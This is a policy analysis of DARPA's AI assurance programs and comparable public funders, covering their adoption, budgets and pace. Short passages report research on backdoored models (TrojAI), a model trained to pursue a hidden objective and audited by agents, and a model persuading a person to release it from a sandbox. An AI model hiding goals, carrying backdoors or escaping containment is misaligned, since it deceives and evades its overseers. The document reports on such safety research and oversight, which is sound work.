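DARPA justifies the program by saying that industry neglects problems with no immediate commercial payoff. The agenda therefore starts from what soldiers and intelligence officers need, but much of it would also be useful to civilians. Hospitals and banks also want to know whether their models have backdoors, and better causal methods would help any developer who suspects that a model has hidden behavior.

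One robustness challenge deals with systems that keep learning from new data while in use, which gives an enemy a permanent way to corrupt them. Safety researchers might want to ask whether the military should deploy such systems at all, but DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make the systems secure. A team that concluded that the military should not deploy them would have trouble fitting that answer into the challenge. A state safety project will tend to have this bias whenever the agencies that want to use a technology also help write the research questions.

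### Will companies use the results?

DARPA's stated reason for funding this research is also a reason to expect companies to ignore it, since they would probably be developing any method with an obvious commercial payoff themselves. An open-source license removes the legal obstacles, but a company would still have to adapt the method to its own models and perhaps accept slower training or higher costs.

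In return, DARPA offers the companies more credibility with national security customers, a say in how the government verifies AI systems, and access to talented university researchers. The companies also helped choose the problems and advise the council, so they will at least know that the results exist. None of the three older programs appears to have given the leading AI companies a comparable say in the agenda.

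The slow adoption of the HACMS tools suggests that a successful demonstration may not be enough to get a method used. AI Forge has an advantage because its government sponsors could require their contractors to use a successful test for backdoors. Those sponsors include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's AI office, which already pays to maintain the XAI Toolkit. DARPA has not announced any such requirement, and the sponsors would first need to see a method that works.

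## Whether DARPA is typical of government research

If other agencies can't run research the way DARPA does, its AI programs are weak evidence about what a larger state project would achieve. Researchers and auditors have studied DARPA and its imitators, mostly in fields such as semiconductors and energy. Several governments now fund AI safety research through other kinds of institution.

### What a program manager adds

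The most detailed account of the job is *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs 2010), which follows four chip technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. Fuchs interviewed about fifty DARPA officials, professors and company engineers, and compared what they said with their publications, their patents and DARPA's archives.

One manager told her how he began funding silicon-germanium research. A UCLA researcher showed him a chart with two data points, which suggested that adding germanium to silicon changed an important electrical property. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and he sent some seed money. He also called a scientist at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million.

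DARPA then required the researchers to present their results to each other at workshops. Two of the leading scientists worked for different organizations and had never published or patented anything together, so the manager may have been the only person who knew what both were doing. IBM later invested its own money, partly because DARPA's interest had convinced the company that the idea was sound. A professor described a similar effect on the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose grants usually came "in a second wave" after DARPA's.

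Managers also paid for rival solutions to the same problem. One persuaded his director to fund six teams because he did not know which approach, if any, would work. If each approach has an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 59 percent with four teams and 74 percent with six.

These practices continued under Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. He tied funding to reviews every six to nine months and put established companies in charge of many teams. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half. Fuchs found that managers still looked for common themes, brought researchers together and gave promising ideas credibility, but now mainly with companies. She argues that earlier studies focused on DARPA's structure and culture and overlooked these informal habits.

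Habits can spread without an act of Congress, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy DARPA. Fuchs's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, written for policymakers in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the approach "bottom-up governance". But her study cannot show how often it works, because she chose technologies that had reached production or that the industry considered potentially critical, and did not compare them with a set of failures. Most of the people she interviewed had also worked for DARPA or taken part in research it supported. Some still dissented, including an employee of one large computing company who said that most of its DARPA-funded work had never produced anything of commercial value.

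According to Fuchs, a program's value depends heavily on whom its manager can bring together. Explainable AI connected computer scientists and psychologists, who would otherwise have had little reason to work together. None of its partners was a big commercial AI laboratory, so it could not help the companies that later built frontier models as the workshops had helped IBM.

### Which problems suit the model

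Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the DARPA model suits research with a clear mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where the usual system of companies and grants works badly. They describe a technology's progress as an S-curve. Improvement is slow at first despite a lot of effort, then speeds up, and finally levels off as the technology approaches its limits. A program manager is most useful near the start of the curve, when nobody knows which approach will succeed and private investors are reluctant to pay to find out.

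This argument is conceptual rather than statistical, but it fits DARPA's assurance programs fairly well. In 2016 there was no accepted way to measure whether an explanation helped anyone, and companies had little commercial reason to develop one. Image robustness looked similar when GARD began, but progress was slowing before the program ended. By then, another four-year program of the same kind would have been a poor investment.

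DARPA's approach does not suit some safety work. A government may need people to test the same safeguard after every update to an AI system, for as long as anyone uses the system. An agency like DARPA could invent the test but would be badly suited to running it for a decade, because that takes permanent staff and steady funding, while DARPA hires people for a few years and expects someone else to take over what they start.

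### How often managers intervene

The best figures on whether managers change course come from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, which Congress created in 2007. Its program managers, called program directors, review each project every quarter. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017) used the agency's internal records to show what happened after those reviews.

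| ARPA-E projects | |
|---|---|
| Average award | $2.3 million |
| Average change in budget | $0.2 million more |
| Average change in length | Half a year longer |
| Projects with at least one added or deleted milestone | At least 45% |
| Completed projects that ended early | 25 of 440 |
| Projects whose program director changed at least once | 70% |

Program directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed crucial milestones and might not recover. About 39 percent of projects were red at some point, but fewer than 6 percent of completed projects ended early. If the two figures cover the same projects, managers stopped fewer than one in six red projects. Their patience was often justified, because about a third of red projects improved to yellow or green by the next quarter.

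ARPA-E's managers adjusted projects far more often than they ended them. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that managers made these adjustments more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose schedule or budget was cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This is at least consistent with managers recognizing failing projects and limiting what they spent on them. It doesn't show that the cuts did harm, since managers were presumably cutting projects that were already weak.

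Frequent changes to milestones make a project's final rating harder to interpret. If a team misses a milestone and the manager deletes it, the project's rating can return to green without technical progress. The National Academies found that ARPA-E's database did not record why a milestone had changed, so outsiders could not tell sensible corrections from lowered standards. It is also unclear whether DARPA was making a sensible correction or lowering its standards when it replaced a promised computational model with a theoretical one in its Explainable AI program.

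The ARPA-E figures also cover manager turnover, for which DARPA is often criticized. Projects that changed managers were no more likely to end early or finish with a red status, and they were more likely to file a patent application. The researchers controlled for a project's initial length but apparently not for later extensions, and longer projects have more time both to lose a manager and to file a patent. Even so, there is no sign that changing managers usually damages a project lasting two or three years.

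ARPA-E's program directors also use their freedom when choosing projects. In a separate study, Goldstein and Kearney found that the directors tended to fund proposals that divided the experts, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance. A funder that ranked proposals by average score would choose one that four reviewers each gave 4 out of 5 over one that received 5, 5, 3 and 2. This matters for AI safety because specialists disagree about which lines of research are promising, and an average of their scores will tend to favor the least controversial.

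DARPA has not published comparable records for its AI programs. A short table of changed milestones, dropped teams and reallocated funding would be enough to show how much its managers steered the programs.

### How often the results are adopted

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tried to measure how often DARPA's results reach users. It looked at 150 programs that DARPA had completed successfully between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. DARPA had had some success, but GAO could not calculate a reliable rate because DARPA defined and tracked adoption inconsistently.

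Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes, for example, DARPA-funded research on keeping algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted the project as a transition because it had gone on to further development, but GAO did not, because the funding for that development had ended. GARD raises the same problem, because DARPA could count the tools it gave to the Pentagon's AI office as a success whether or not anyone uses them.

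Other figures do not show whether DARPA's adoption rate is typical. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* counted more than 120 DARPA products or technologies in fielded systems over forty years, and about five a year in the last decade it covered. DARPA completed about 30 programs a year in the period GAO studied. If five technologies a year were still being adopted then, that would be roughly one for every six programs. But the two counts cover different periods, and one program can produce several technologies. In 2013 GAO found that other defense programs, created specifically to move technology to users, reported adoption of over 70 percent of their projects. Those programs start with technology that is closer to use, so a much higher rate is unsurprising.

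To find out why some programs succeed, GAO examined ten chosen at random. It identified four factors:

- military or commercial demand for the technology;
- a link to a field in which DARPA has a lasting interest;
- cooperation with the organizations that might adopt the results;
- clearly defined technical goals that the program achieved.

The first two were the most important, and they were usually visible when a program began. Ten cases are enough to suggest explanations but not to estimate a rate. If five of the ten had succeeded, for instance, the true success rate could plausibly have been from about 19 to 81 percent.

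HACMS, DARPA's program to build software that attackers can't break into, shows how much demand matters. It met its technical goal, and DARPA stayed interested in the field for years, but military offices did not much want the tools. Assurance research will often have this problem because it produces evidence that a system may not be safe, and an office trying to meet a deadline has little reason to ask for that.

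GAO recommended that DARPA regularly assess its plans for adoption, train managers better and share more technical data. The defense department disagreed with the specific measures, arguing that DARPA already discussed adoption throughout a program and that tailored training suited managers who stayed only a few years. DARPA moved its support team for adoption onto the director's staff, but by June 2018 it planned nothing further, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. GAO does not appear to have repeated the study, so there is no official adoption rate for the years when DARPA's AI assurance programs ended.

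### The legal exceptions

DARPA's freedom rests partly on law, but few of its legal powers are still unique.

| Power | What it allows | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Special hiring | Appointing scientists and engineers outside normal civil service rules | Selected military laboratories and several other defense offices; ARPA-E and ARPA-H under their own laws |
| Staff on loan | Borrowing people from universities and other outside employers, who can keep their jobs there | Most federal agencies |
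| "Other transactions" | Signing research agreements free of most procurement rules | The whole defense department, NASA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H, among others |
| Choice of projects | Departing from reviewers' rankings | ARPA-E |

The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* covers DARPA and the military laboratories in the same section. Congress has since added other offices, including the Pentagon's office for operational testing. DARPA combines this hiring authority with several other ways of bringing people in, such as a program for people from private companies. The rules are complicated enough that DARPA offered up to $195,200 a year for a specialist to manage pay under them (*Management and Program Analyst Job in Arlington, VA*, 2025).

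According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law governing ARPA-E requires program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. This requirement goes further than DARPA's customs. The law also gives program directors three-year terms, which the agency can renew.

Contracting has changed most. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made "other transactions" and similar flexible methods the default for certain software purchases, and in April the President ordered the defense department to prefer them for its purchases generally, as GAO reports. DARPA received the power to use other transactions in 1989 as an exception, and their use is becoming normal practice across the department.

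DARPA's legal freedom allows it to move quickly but doesn't guarantee that it will. The agency could use "other transactions" for Explainable AI, yet it still took nine months to start the program. Most of the delay came from inviting proposals, choosing among them and negotiating terms, steps that no hiring or procurement exemption removes.

ARPA-H, the health agency that Congress created in 2022, shows that exemptions do not guarantee a full staff either. It can appoint staff outside the civil service laws, and Government Executive (2025) reports that its director can set base pay as high as the President's salary. By the time of GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024), it had 118 employees, 66 of them scientific staff. Most of the scientists were hired through an expedited process, but GAO found that the agency had no process for planning its workforce. That matters because program managers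 generally leave after three years, so the agency has to replace about a third of them each year to stay the same size.

### Other state funders of AI safety

Five other public efforts show how governments fund or carry out AI safety research without DARPA.

| Effort | Start | Form |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' version of DARPA | 2019 | Research teams compete to detect backdoors in AI models |
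| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | Grants to university researchers, mostly for about three years |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Government researchers test models and fund outside work |
| US federal AI standards center | 2023 | Government staff develop tests and evaluate models |
| Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA | 2024 | Research on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees |

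DARPA does not clearly start programs faster than a conventional funder. NSF published its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in early 2023 and announced the first grants, worth $10.9 million, at the end of October. That took eight or nine months, about as long as DARPA took for Explainable AI, even though NSF relies on panels of outside reviewers, which DARPA's admirers regard as slow. Philanthropic funders also contributed to the NSF program. The UK institute opened a grant scheme for alignment research in July 2025 and announced the first recipients about seven months later.

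Governments have started fastest when they hired researchers themselves. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and made the taskforce a permanent institute that November, when technical staff were already at work. The institute's researchers can switch to testing a new model as soon as a company gives them access, without a new call for proposals. A nationalized project would look more like this than like DARPA's arrangement, because the state employs the people who do the work. But testing models is different from long-term research, and it depends on the companies' cooperation.

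The US center has had a less secure position. The government set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. Changing priorities can affect any agency, but a small office inside a larger one has little protection when a new administration takes office.

The most sensitive judgments about frontier models have gone to the intelligence agencies. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outsider with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, and that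 NIST publish the criteria by which companies qualify for early access to these models. DARPA's practice of separating evaluators from the teams they test would be a useful precedent, though DARPA did not fully follow it in Assured Autonomy.

NIST has kept building tests. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that the platform would grade models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data. Test data that developers have not seen is valuable because a model cannot have learned the answers in advance.

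### Changing the plan

TrojAI kept up with the field by running in rounds, each of which could use a different kind of model. IARPA paid research teams to build backdoor detectors, and NIST gave the teams collections of models, some of which contained a backdoor. NIST then ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen. The first public round, in 2020, used image classifiers. Language classifiers followed in 2021, and by 2024 the teams were working on large language models.

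The evaluator could change the problem without ending the program or issuing a new call for proposals. NIST also put scores on a public leaderboard, so outsiders could see how well detectors did. DARPA does not appear to have done the same for GARD. IARPA copied DARPA's structure and improved on its practice, at least in publishing scores.

ARIA made a more drastic change. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program began with an ambitious plan by program director David Dalrymple. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the setting in which an AI system acts, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm. An AI system would then propose an action with a proof that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would check the proof before anyone carried out the action.

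ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. It planned to give one new organization £18 million to do much of the machine learning work. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and shifted its effort toward the mathematical tools, because commercial models were improving so quickly at mathematics and programming that specially trained systems no longer looked like the best use of the money.

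ARIA saw that companies were going to supply one part of its plan anyway and stopped paying for it. The DARPA model is supposed to make this kind of decision possible, yet it is hard to find an equally clear public example among DARPA's own assurance programs. But organizations had spent months preparing bids, and ARIA now depends more on models that it doesn't control.

NSF has the least freedom to redirect research after awarding a grant. A professor with a three-year grant can choose to follow the field, as DARPA's researchers did when they moved to language models, but NSF has few ways to require it. That may be an advantage for basic research, because a researcher with a secure grant can spend two years on an unfashionable problem without having to justify it every quarter.

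### Can other governments copy it?

There is good evidence that the DARPA model works outside DARPA. ARPA-E's managers use their powers as Congress intended, and IARPA and ARIA have both adapted AI safety programs to a changing field. UMass Amherst reports that startups ARPA-E funded in 2010 later patented at twice the rate of similar firms, while clean-energy startups with other government funding had no such advantage. A patent is not yet a useful product, and ARPA-E may have picked startups that would have done well anyway, though picking well is a large part of what the model is meant to do.

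The opposing view is that DARPA works because it is small and well protected, and because slower institutions do what it leaves out. ARPA-E's experience partly supports this. Its budget has been about a tenth of DARPA's, and unlike DARPA, it has faced the possibility each year of losing all its funding. It therefore sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, often for three years, and has little capacity for the long campaigns DARPA can sustain. The National Academies considered this difference in the size and security of funding the most important one between the two agencies.

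During the first Trump administration, the Department of Energy began reviewing its funding awards, including ARPA-E's, against the administration's priorities. Researchers whom ARPA-E had already selected did not know whether they would be paid, and GAO found that the review delayed projects and caused staffing difficulties. ARPA-E's program directors still had their legal powers but could do little with them while the department held up the money.

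Politics has affected DARPA too. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred military funding for research without a direct or apparent relationship to a military function. The law did not last long, but Fuchs reports that it shortened the time horizons of defense research for much longer. Tether's changes followed a new administration's demand for more military results, and the wars after 2001 added to the pressure. DARPA has always depended on its superiors to protect it from such pressure, and their support can weaken in a crisis.

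DARPA also depends on other institutions more than its reputation suggests. Universities train its researchers and supply many of its managers, and NSF and companies often pay for the next stage of a successful idea. If a government replaced all of its research funding with copies of DARPA, it would have few people to continue the projects it started.

The practices seem fairly easy to copy, and the legal powers have already spread. Funding that a parent department cannot easily freeze is harder to obtain. The effect of size has been tested least. DARPA has about a hundred managers, and ARPA-E and ARPA-H are smaller. Nobody has shown that the model works in an organization with thousands of researchers, where a director could not know every manager and question every program.

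### Would it survive inside a nationalized project?

A DARPA manager's strongest power is to drop one team and pay another, and a single national AI project would weaken that power. If the government has merged the leading laboratories, there may be no other team with the necessary models and computers. A manager could still set up rival groups inside the project, as the manager in Fuchs's study did when he had IBM and another laboratory work on competing chip designs. But the project's leaders would have to accept the duplication while both groups were asking for scarce computing power.

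Recruitment would be harder too. People accept a short appointment at DARPA because they can go back to a university or company afterwards. If most frontier research were secret and happened in one place, a safety manager who made enemies in the project would have few comparable jobs to go to. That would weaken the independence that fixed terms are meant to provide.

Secrecy could, however, make a manager's role in connecting researchers more valuable. The Manhattan Project divided its work into compartments, and a secret AI project would probably do the same. Safety researchers in one compartment might then repeat a mistake that another had already corrected. A manager with permission to see into several compartments could notice common problems and bring the right people together, as DARPA's chip managers did with rival scientists.

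To work, a safety program within a larger AI project would need guarantees that DARPA's example suggests but that the project's leaders might resist. It would need its own budget, a reserved share of the computers, and the power to hire people and end contracts without the rest of the project's permission. Its director would have to report to someone above the people in charge of building more capable models, who could otherwise delay safety work whenever a deadline approached.

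DARPA was created in response to a similar problem. Many people blamed rivalry between the military services for the Soviet lead in space, so Eisenhower's government set up an agency that belonged to none of them. A government could likewise place its safety program outside the organization that builds the models. The program would then need a legal right to study those models, including their internal workings, because otherwise it would have less access than the developers' own safety staff.

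## The programs' pace compared with the pace of AI capabilities

Each of DARPA's three older assurance programs took almost five years from the call for proposals to its scheduled end. The table lists their dates, and those of AI Forge, alongside the main advances in language models.

| Program | Call | Starting delay | Length | End | AI milestones in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | August 2016 | 272 days | 48 months | May 2021 (scheduled) | Transformer paper (June 2017), GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020) |
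| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 | 8½ to 11½ months | 48 months | April 2022 (planned) | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| GARD | February 2019 | 292 days (planned) | 48 months | About November 2023 | GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| AI Forge | Summer 2026 | No awards announced by early December | 12 months per project | Late 2027 at the earliest | Models that finish tasks of 12 hours or more |

DARPA was unlucky with some of these dates. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, a month after Explainable AI's kickoff meeting. DARPA's call for GARD, which made work on text optional, came out two days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Few people in 2017 or 2019 saw how important these events were, and a private funder with a fixed four-year plan would have had the same problem.

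### How much changes in 48 months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is likely to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

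If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then over *t* days it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the recent period was about 129 days by October 2026. The next table applies the 196.5-day and 129-day figures to DARPA's timetables.

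| Period | Growth at 196.5 days per doubling | Growth at 129 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, one AI Forge cycle | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 292 days, GARD's starting delay | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| One year, one AI Forge project | 3.6 times | 7.1 times |
| 48 months, one of the older programs | 170 times | 2,600 times |

Recent progress was slightly faster than the table suggests. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 295 days later. The longest measured time horizon grew sixfold between those releases, a period about as long as DARPA set aside to get GARD started.

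The 48-month figures are much less certain. The margin of error on METR's latest estimate of the doubling time runs from 104 to 158 days, which implies growth of anywhere from about 600 to 17,000 times over four years. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's data to put growth since 2024 at about ten times a year, but predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

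AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR has few tasks left that the latest models cannot do, and Metavert lists several newer models with no measured horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes. Software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular automated test. The absolute numbers therefore probably overstate what the models can do, although the trend is too steep for such corrections to matter much.

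Safety research does not become obsolete as fast as time horizons grow. GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 are both transformers, and a method for examining one may work on the other. The growth figures are a better guide to how quickly the stakes rise. A safeguard that was good enough for a model doing ten-minute jobs under supervision may be inadequate for one that works alone for a day, even if both have the same design.

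### What the programs cost

The Defense Department's budget books give yearly figures for each program. Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy appear in DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), and GARD appears in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019).

| $ million, by fiscal year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 17.45 | 18.83 | 26.05 |
| Assured Autonomy | 15.70 | 17.52 | 25.55 |
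| GARD | – | 6.10 | 17.24 |
| Total | 33.15 | 42.45 | 68.84 |

Explainable AI had twelve research teams, so each could have received an average of at most about $1.5 million in 2018. That is also the limit for an AI Forge project in its first cycle, though AI Forge pays for computing separately.

DARPA was increasing its overall AI spending faster than its spending on assurance. Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy belonged to a budget project for AI and human-machine cooperation, which grew from $69 million in 2018 to a requested $161 million for 2020. The two programs' share of the project's budget fell from almost half to about a third, as DARPA added programs to merge databases, interpret chains of events and automate military paperwork. GARD was in a different part of the budget, so assurance's share of all DARPA's AI spending may have fallen less.

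The budget did not rise quickly after ChatGPT's release either. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* shows that the budget line containing both programs went from $383 million in 2023 to a requested $333 million for 2024. DARPA sent Congress that request in March 2023, just over three months after the release, and must have prepared most of it earlier, which shows how far ahead a government has to plan its spending. The drop does not prove that AI research lost money, because the line also pays for cybersecurity and DARPA often moves programs between lines.

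The budget books also show some slippage. DARPA listed GARD research in its plans for fiscal year 2019, which ended in September 2019, but told bidders to assume a start that December. In March 2019 it was still telling Congress that Explainable AI would deliver a computational model that could predict how well explanations work, though the program was already scaling back that aim.

### Compared with the frontier laboratories

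DARPA once spent about as much on AI assurance as OpenAI spent in total. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 shows $7.9 million for cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $30 million that year. DARPA spent slightly more than that on Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy in 2018. Google's DeepMind was much larger, with expenses of about $440 million in 2017.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies spending of almost $9 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024. DARPA sought much more for AI as a whole. Albon, in *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies*, reports that the agency requested $412 million for AI in 2023, about a tenth of its budget. DefenseScoop reports that by March 2024 DARPA had put more than $2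 billion into AI Next, a campaign it began in 2018. Most of that money went to making AI more useful to the military.

These figures cannot show whether states are bad at safety research, because they compare state safety work with private capabilities work. Safety research might lag because governments are slow, or because safety attracts less money and is harder to measure wherever people do it. Anyone considering a government takeover of AI development needs to know whether state control would slow safety research more than it slows capabilities research. The best available evidence is the comparison between DARPA's safety programs and the capabilities programs it ran under the same rules.

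### DARPA's own capability programs

DARPA announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in May 2019, three months after its call for GARD. It wanted AI to fly a fighter jet in a dogfight, partly to find out how far pilots would trust it. DARPA first held a contest in a simulator. In August 2020 the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

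Getting AI to fly real aircraft took longer. AI first flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in December 2022 and fought a mock dogfight against a crewed jet in September 2023. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the AI pursuing another aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour.

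In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit built by several ACE performers. The kit does not change the jet's core software, and the pilot can take back control with a switch. The flight came seven years after DARPA announced ACE, so the agency's capability research is not especially fast.

DARPA's follow-on program, AI Reinforcements (AIR), deals with combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. DARPA's notice of the call, *AI Reinforcements (AIR)* (2023), is dated February 9, 2023, and gave bidders until March 17. They had 36 days, compared with 58 for GARD. Lockheed Martin announced its AIR contract in July 2024, 17 months after the call, while Intel (2020) announced its place in GARD 14 months after that program's call. Neither figure measures the delay before work began, but there is no sign here that DARPA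 awards contracts faster for a fighter program than for a safety program.

The AI Cyber Challenge was faster. DARPA announced it in August 2023 as a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and fix flaws in software. It held a semifinal in August 2024 and a final in August 2025, in which the systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest, which gave it a link to leading laboratories that Explainable AI lacked.

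| Program | Purpose | From announcement or call to first major public result |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Safety | About 30 months, first formal evaluations |
| GARD | Safety | 34 months, release of its test tools |
| ACE | Capability | 15 months, simulated dogfights |
| AIR | Capability | 41 months, AI flights on converted F-16s |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Capability, for defense | 12 months, semifinal |

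The results in the table differ in kind, and five programs are too few for an average to mean much, but the two quickest were contests. People can start work on a contest before DARPA has negotiated a contract with them, and contests suit problems with a clear winner, such as a dogfight or a hunt for planted bugs. There was no agreed way to score explanations, but the intelligence agencies' TrojAI program ran similar competitions for detecting backdoors.

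DARPA also responded to language models with a capability program before an assurance program. It announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a bug-finding contest, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, and AI Quantified, its program for guarantees about what such models can do, 18 months after the release. Work on AI Quantified apparently began when the contest was almost over. Part of the reason must be that language models could already find bugs to some extent, whereas nobody knew how to give a mathematical guarantee about a language model. The line between the two kinds of program isn't sharp, because finding software flaws also makes the world safer if defenders find them first.

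The clearest difference is in adoption. The Air Force helped pay for and run the F-16 conversions, and AIR will use the converted jets to test its own software. James Valpiani, the program manager, was due to leave DARPA that month, but his deputy, Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory, stayed on, so the program kept someone who knew it and worked for its future user.

The older X-62A is also still in use. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that AI flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find its targets. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights at close range by September 2026.

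None of the assurance programs can match this. The closest is the XAI Toolkit, which a Pentagon office pays a company to maintain. The Air Force wants uncrewed aircraft and assigned its own people to get them, while no military service was waiting for better explanations of AI decisions or for image classifiers that are harder to fool. On this evidence, state control delays the start of capabilities and safety research about equally, but it is then harder to find someone who wants the results of the safety research.

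ACE also suggests a partial remedy. The AI could beat a pilot in a simulator in 2020, but it took another three years to bring it safely into a real dogfight, because a crash would have killed someone and ended the program. The engineers building the capability had to solve the safety problems before they could go further, which guaranteed demand for the safety work. A chatbot's failures are less visible, so its developers feel less of this pressure.

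### Safety research inside a company

Private safety research can move much faster than DARPA can start a program. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

By late July, about 19 weeks later, Anthropic had published *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which described AI agents that could attempt the same audit alone. One agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of its attempts, and in 42 percent when it pooled findings from many parallel investigations. Anthropic was also using such agents to help examine Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Nineteen weeks after DARPA called for GARD proposals, it had received them but did not plan to start work for another five months.

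The company's researchers did not need a call for proposals or a contract, and they already had the model, the computers and a test with a known answer. They were also extending their own work, which is easier than starting something new. The watermark for machine-written text is a fairer comparison. A team with GARD money published it two months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers on a government grant can evidently work as quickly as a company's once they are funded, and the slow part is setting up a DARPA program.

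Anthropic's faster work also has drawbacks. The company chose the problem, built the test, graded the results and decided what to publish. An agent that misses the hidden goal most of the time is a promising research tool but a poor safeguard. Companies also do not disclose their safety spending, so nobody can compare it with DARPA's budgets.

### Which results outlast a change of model?

The older programs' results may still be useful even though their models are out of date. How long a result stays useful depends mostly on whether it concerns people, mathematics or one particular kind of model.

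| Result | What became of it after the shift to language models |
|---|---|
| Experiments that compare users with and without explanations | Army researchers used the same design for GPT-4o's explanations |
| GARD's measure of how much lost accuracy a defense recovers | Works for attacks on chatbots, with the same blind spots |
| Methods for examining a network's internal activity | Researchers adapted them from image models to GPT-2 XL |
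| Proofs about ordinary software | Unaffected |
| Proofs about a particular neural network | Still true, but only of that network |
| Adversarial training against small changes to images | Did not transfer to chatbots |

Findings about people should last longest. Users in the Texas A&M team's study and in later ones understood an AI better, or trusted it more, without making better decisions. This should still hold for new models, even though they write more persuasive explanations, because the people reading them have not changed. Oregon State's finding that a structured review procedure helps people find an agent's flaws should also last, but the experiment would have to be repeated with a modern agent to be sure, and the exact numbers would certainly be different.

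Evaluation measures last if they rely on few assumptions about the model. GARD's main formula needs only three accuracy figures, so it works for any system with right and wrong answers. But the usual limit on an attacker, which allows each color value in an image to change by only a few steps, can't be applied to text.

A proof that a network always turns an aircraft away from danger remains true of that network, but if engineers retrain it, they have to prove the property again. The verification tools stay useful longer than the proofs, and they have kept improving, though not nearly fast enough to handle frontier models.

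Proofs about ordinary software have held up best, because programs still run on the same kinds of processor and follow the same logic. Fisher (2025) lists ten DARPA programs in this area between 2011 and 2025, beginning with HACMS. This work may become more relevant to AI safety. If engineers can prove that a sealed-off part of a computer stays sealed, the proof covers any program that runs inside, including an AI model developed later. The proof would not prevent the model from persuading a person to let it out, and it depends on the hardware working as specified.

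DARPA released GARD's testing tools to the public in 2021, but free tools soon stop working with newer models and programming libraries unless somebody updates them. The XAI Toolkit has lasted because the Pentagon kept paying for it.

Most of what the teams built to solve the immediate problem has aged badly, such as particular defenses, heat maps for particular classifiers, and a taxiing network that Boeing never meant to use. This was the largest part of the work. The results that have lasted are mainly ways of finding out whether a system is safe, and they do not show how to make a frontier model safe.

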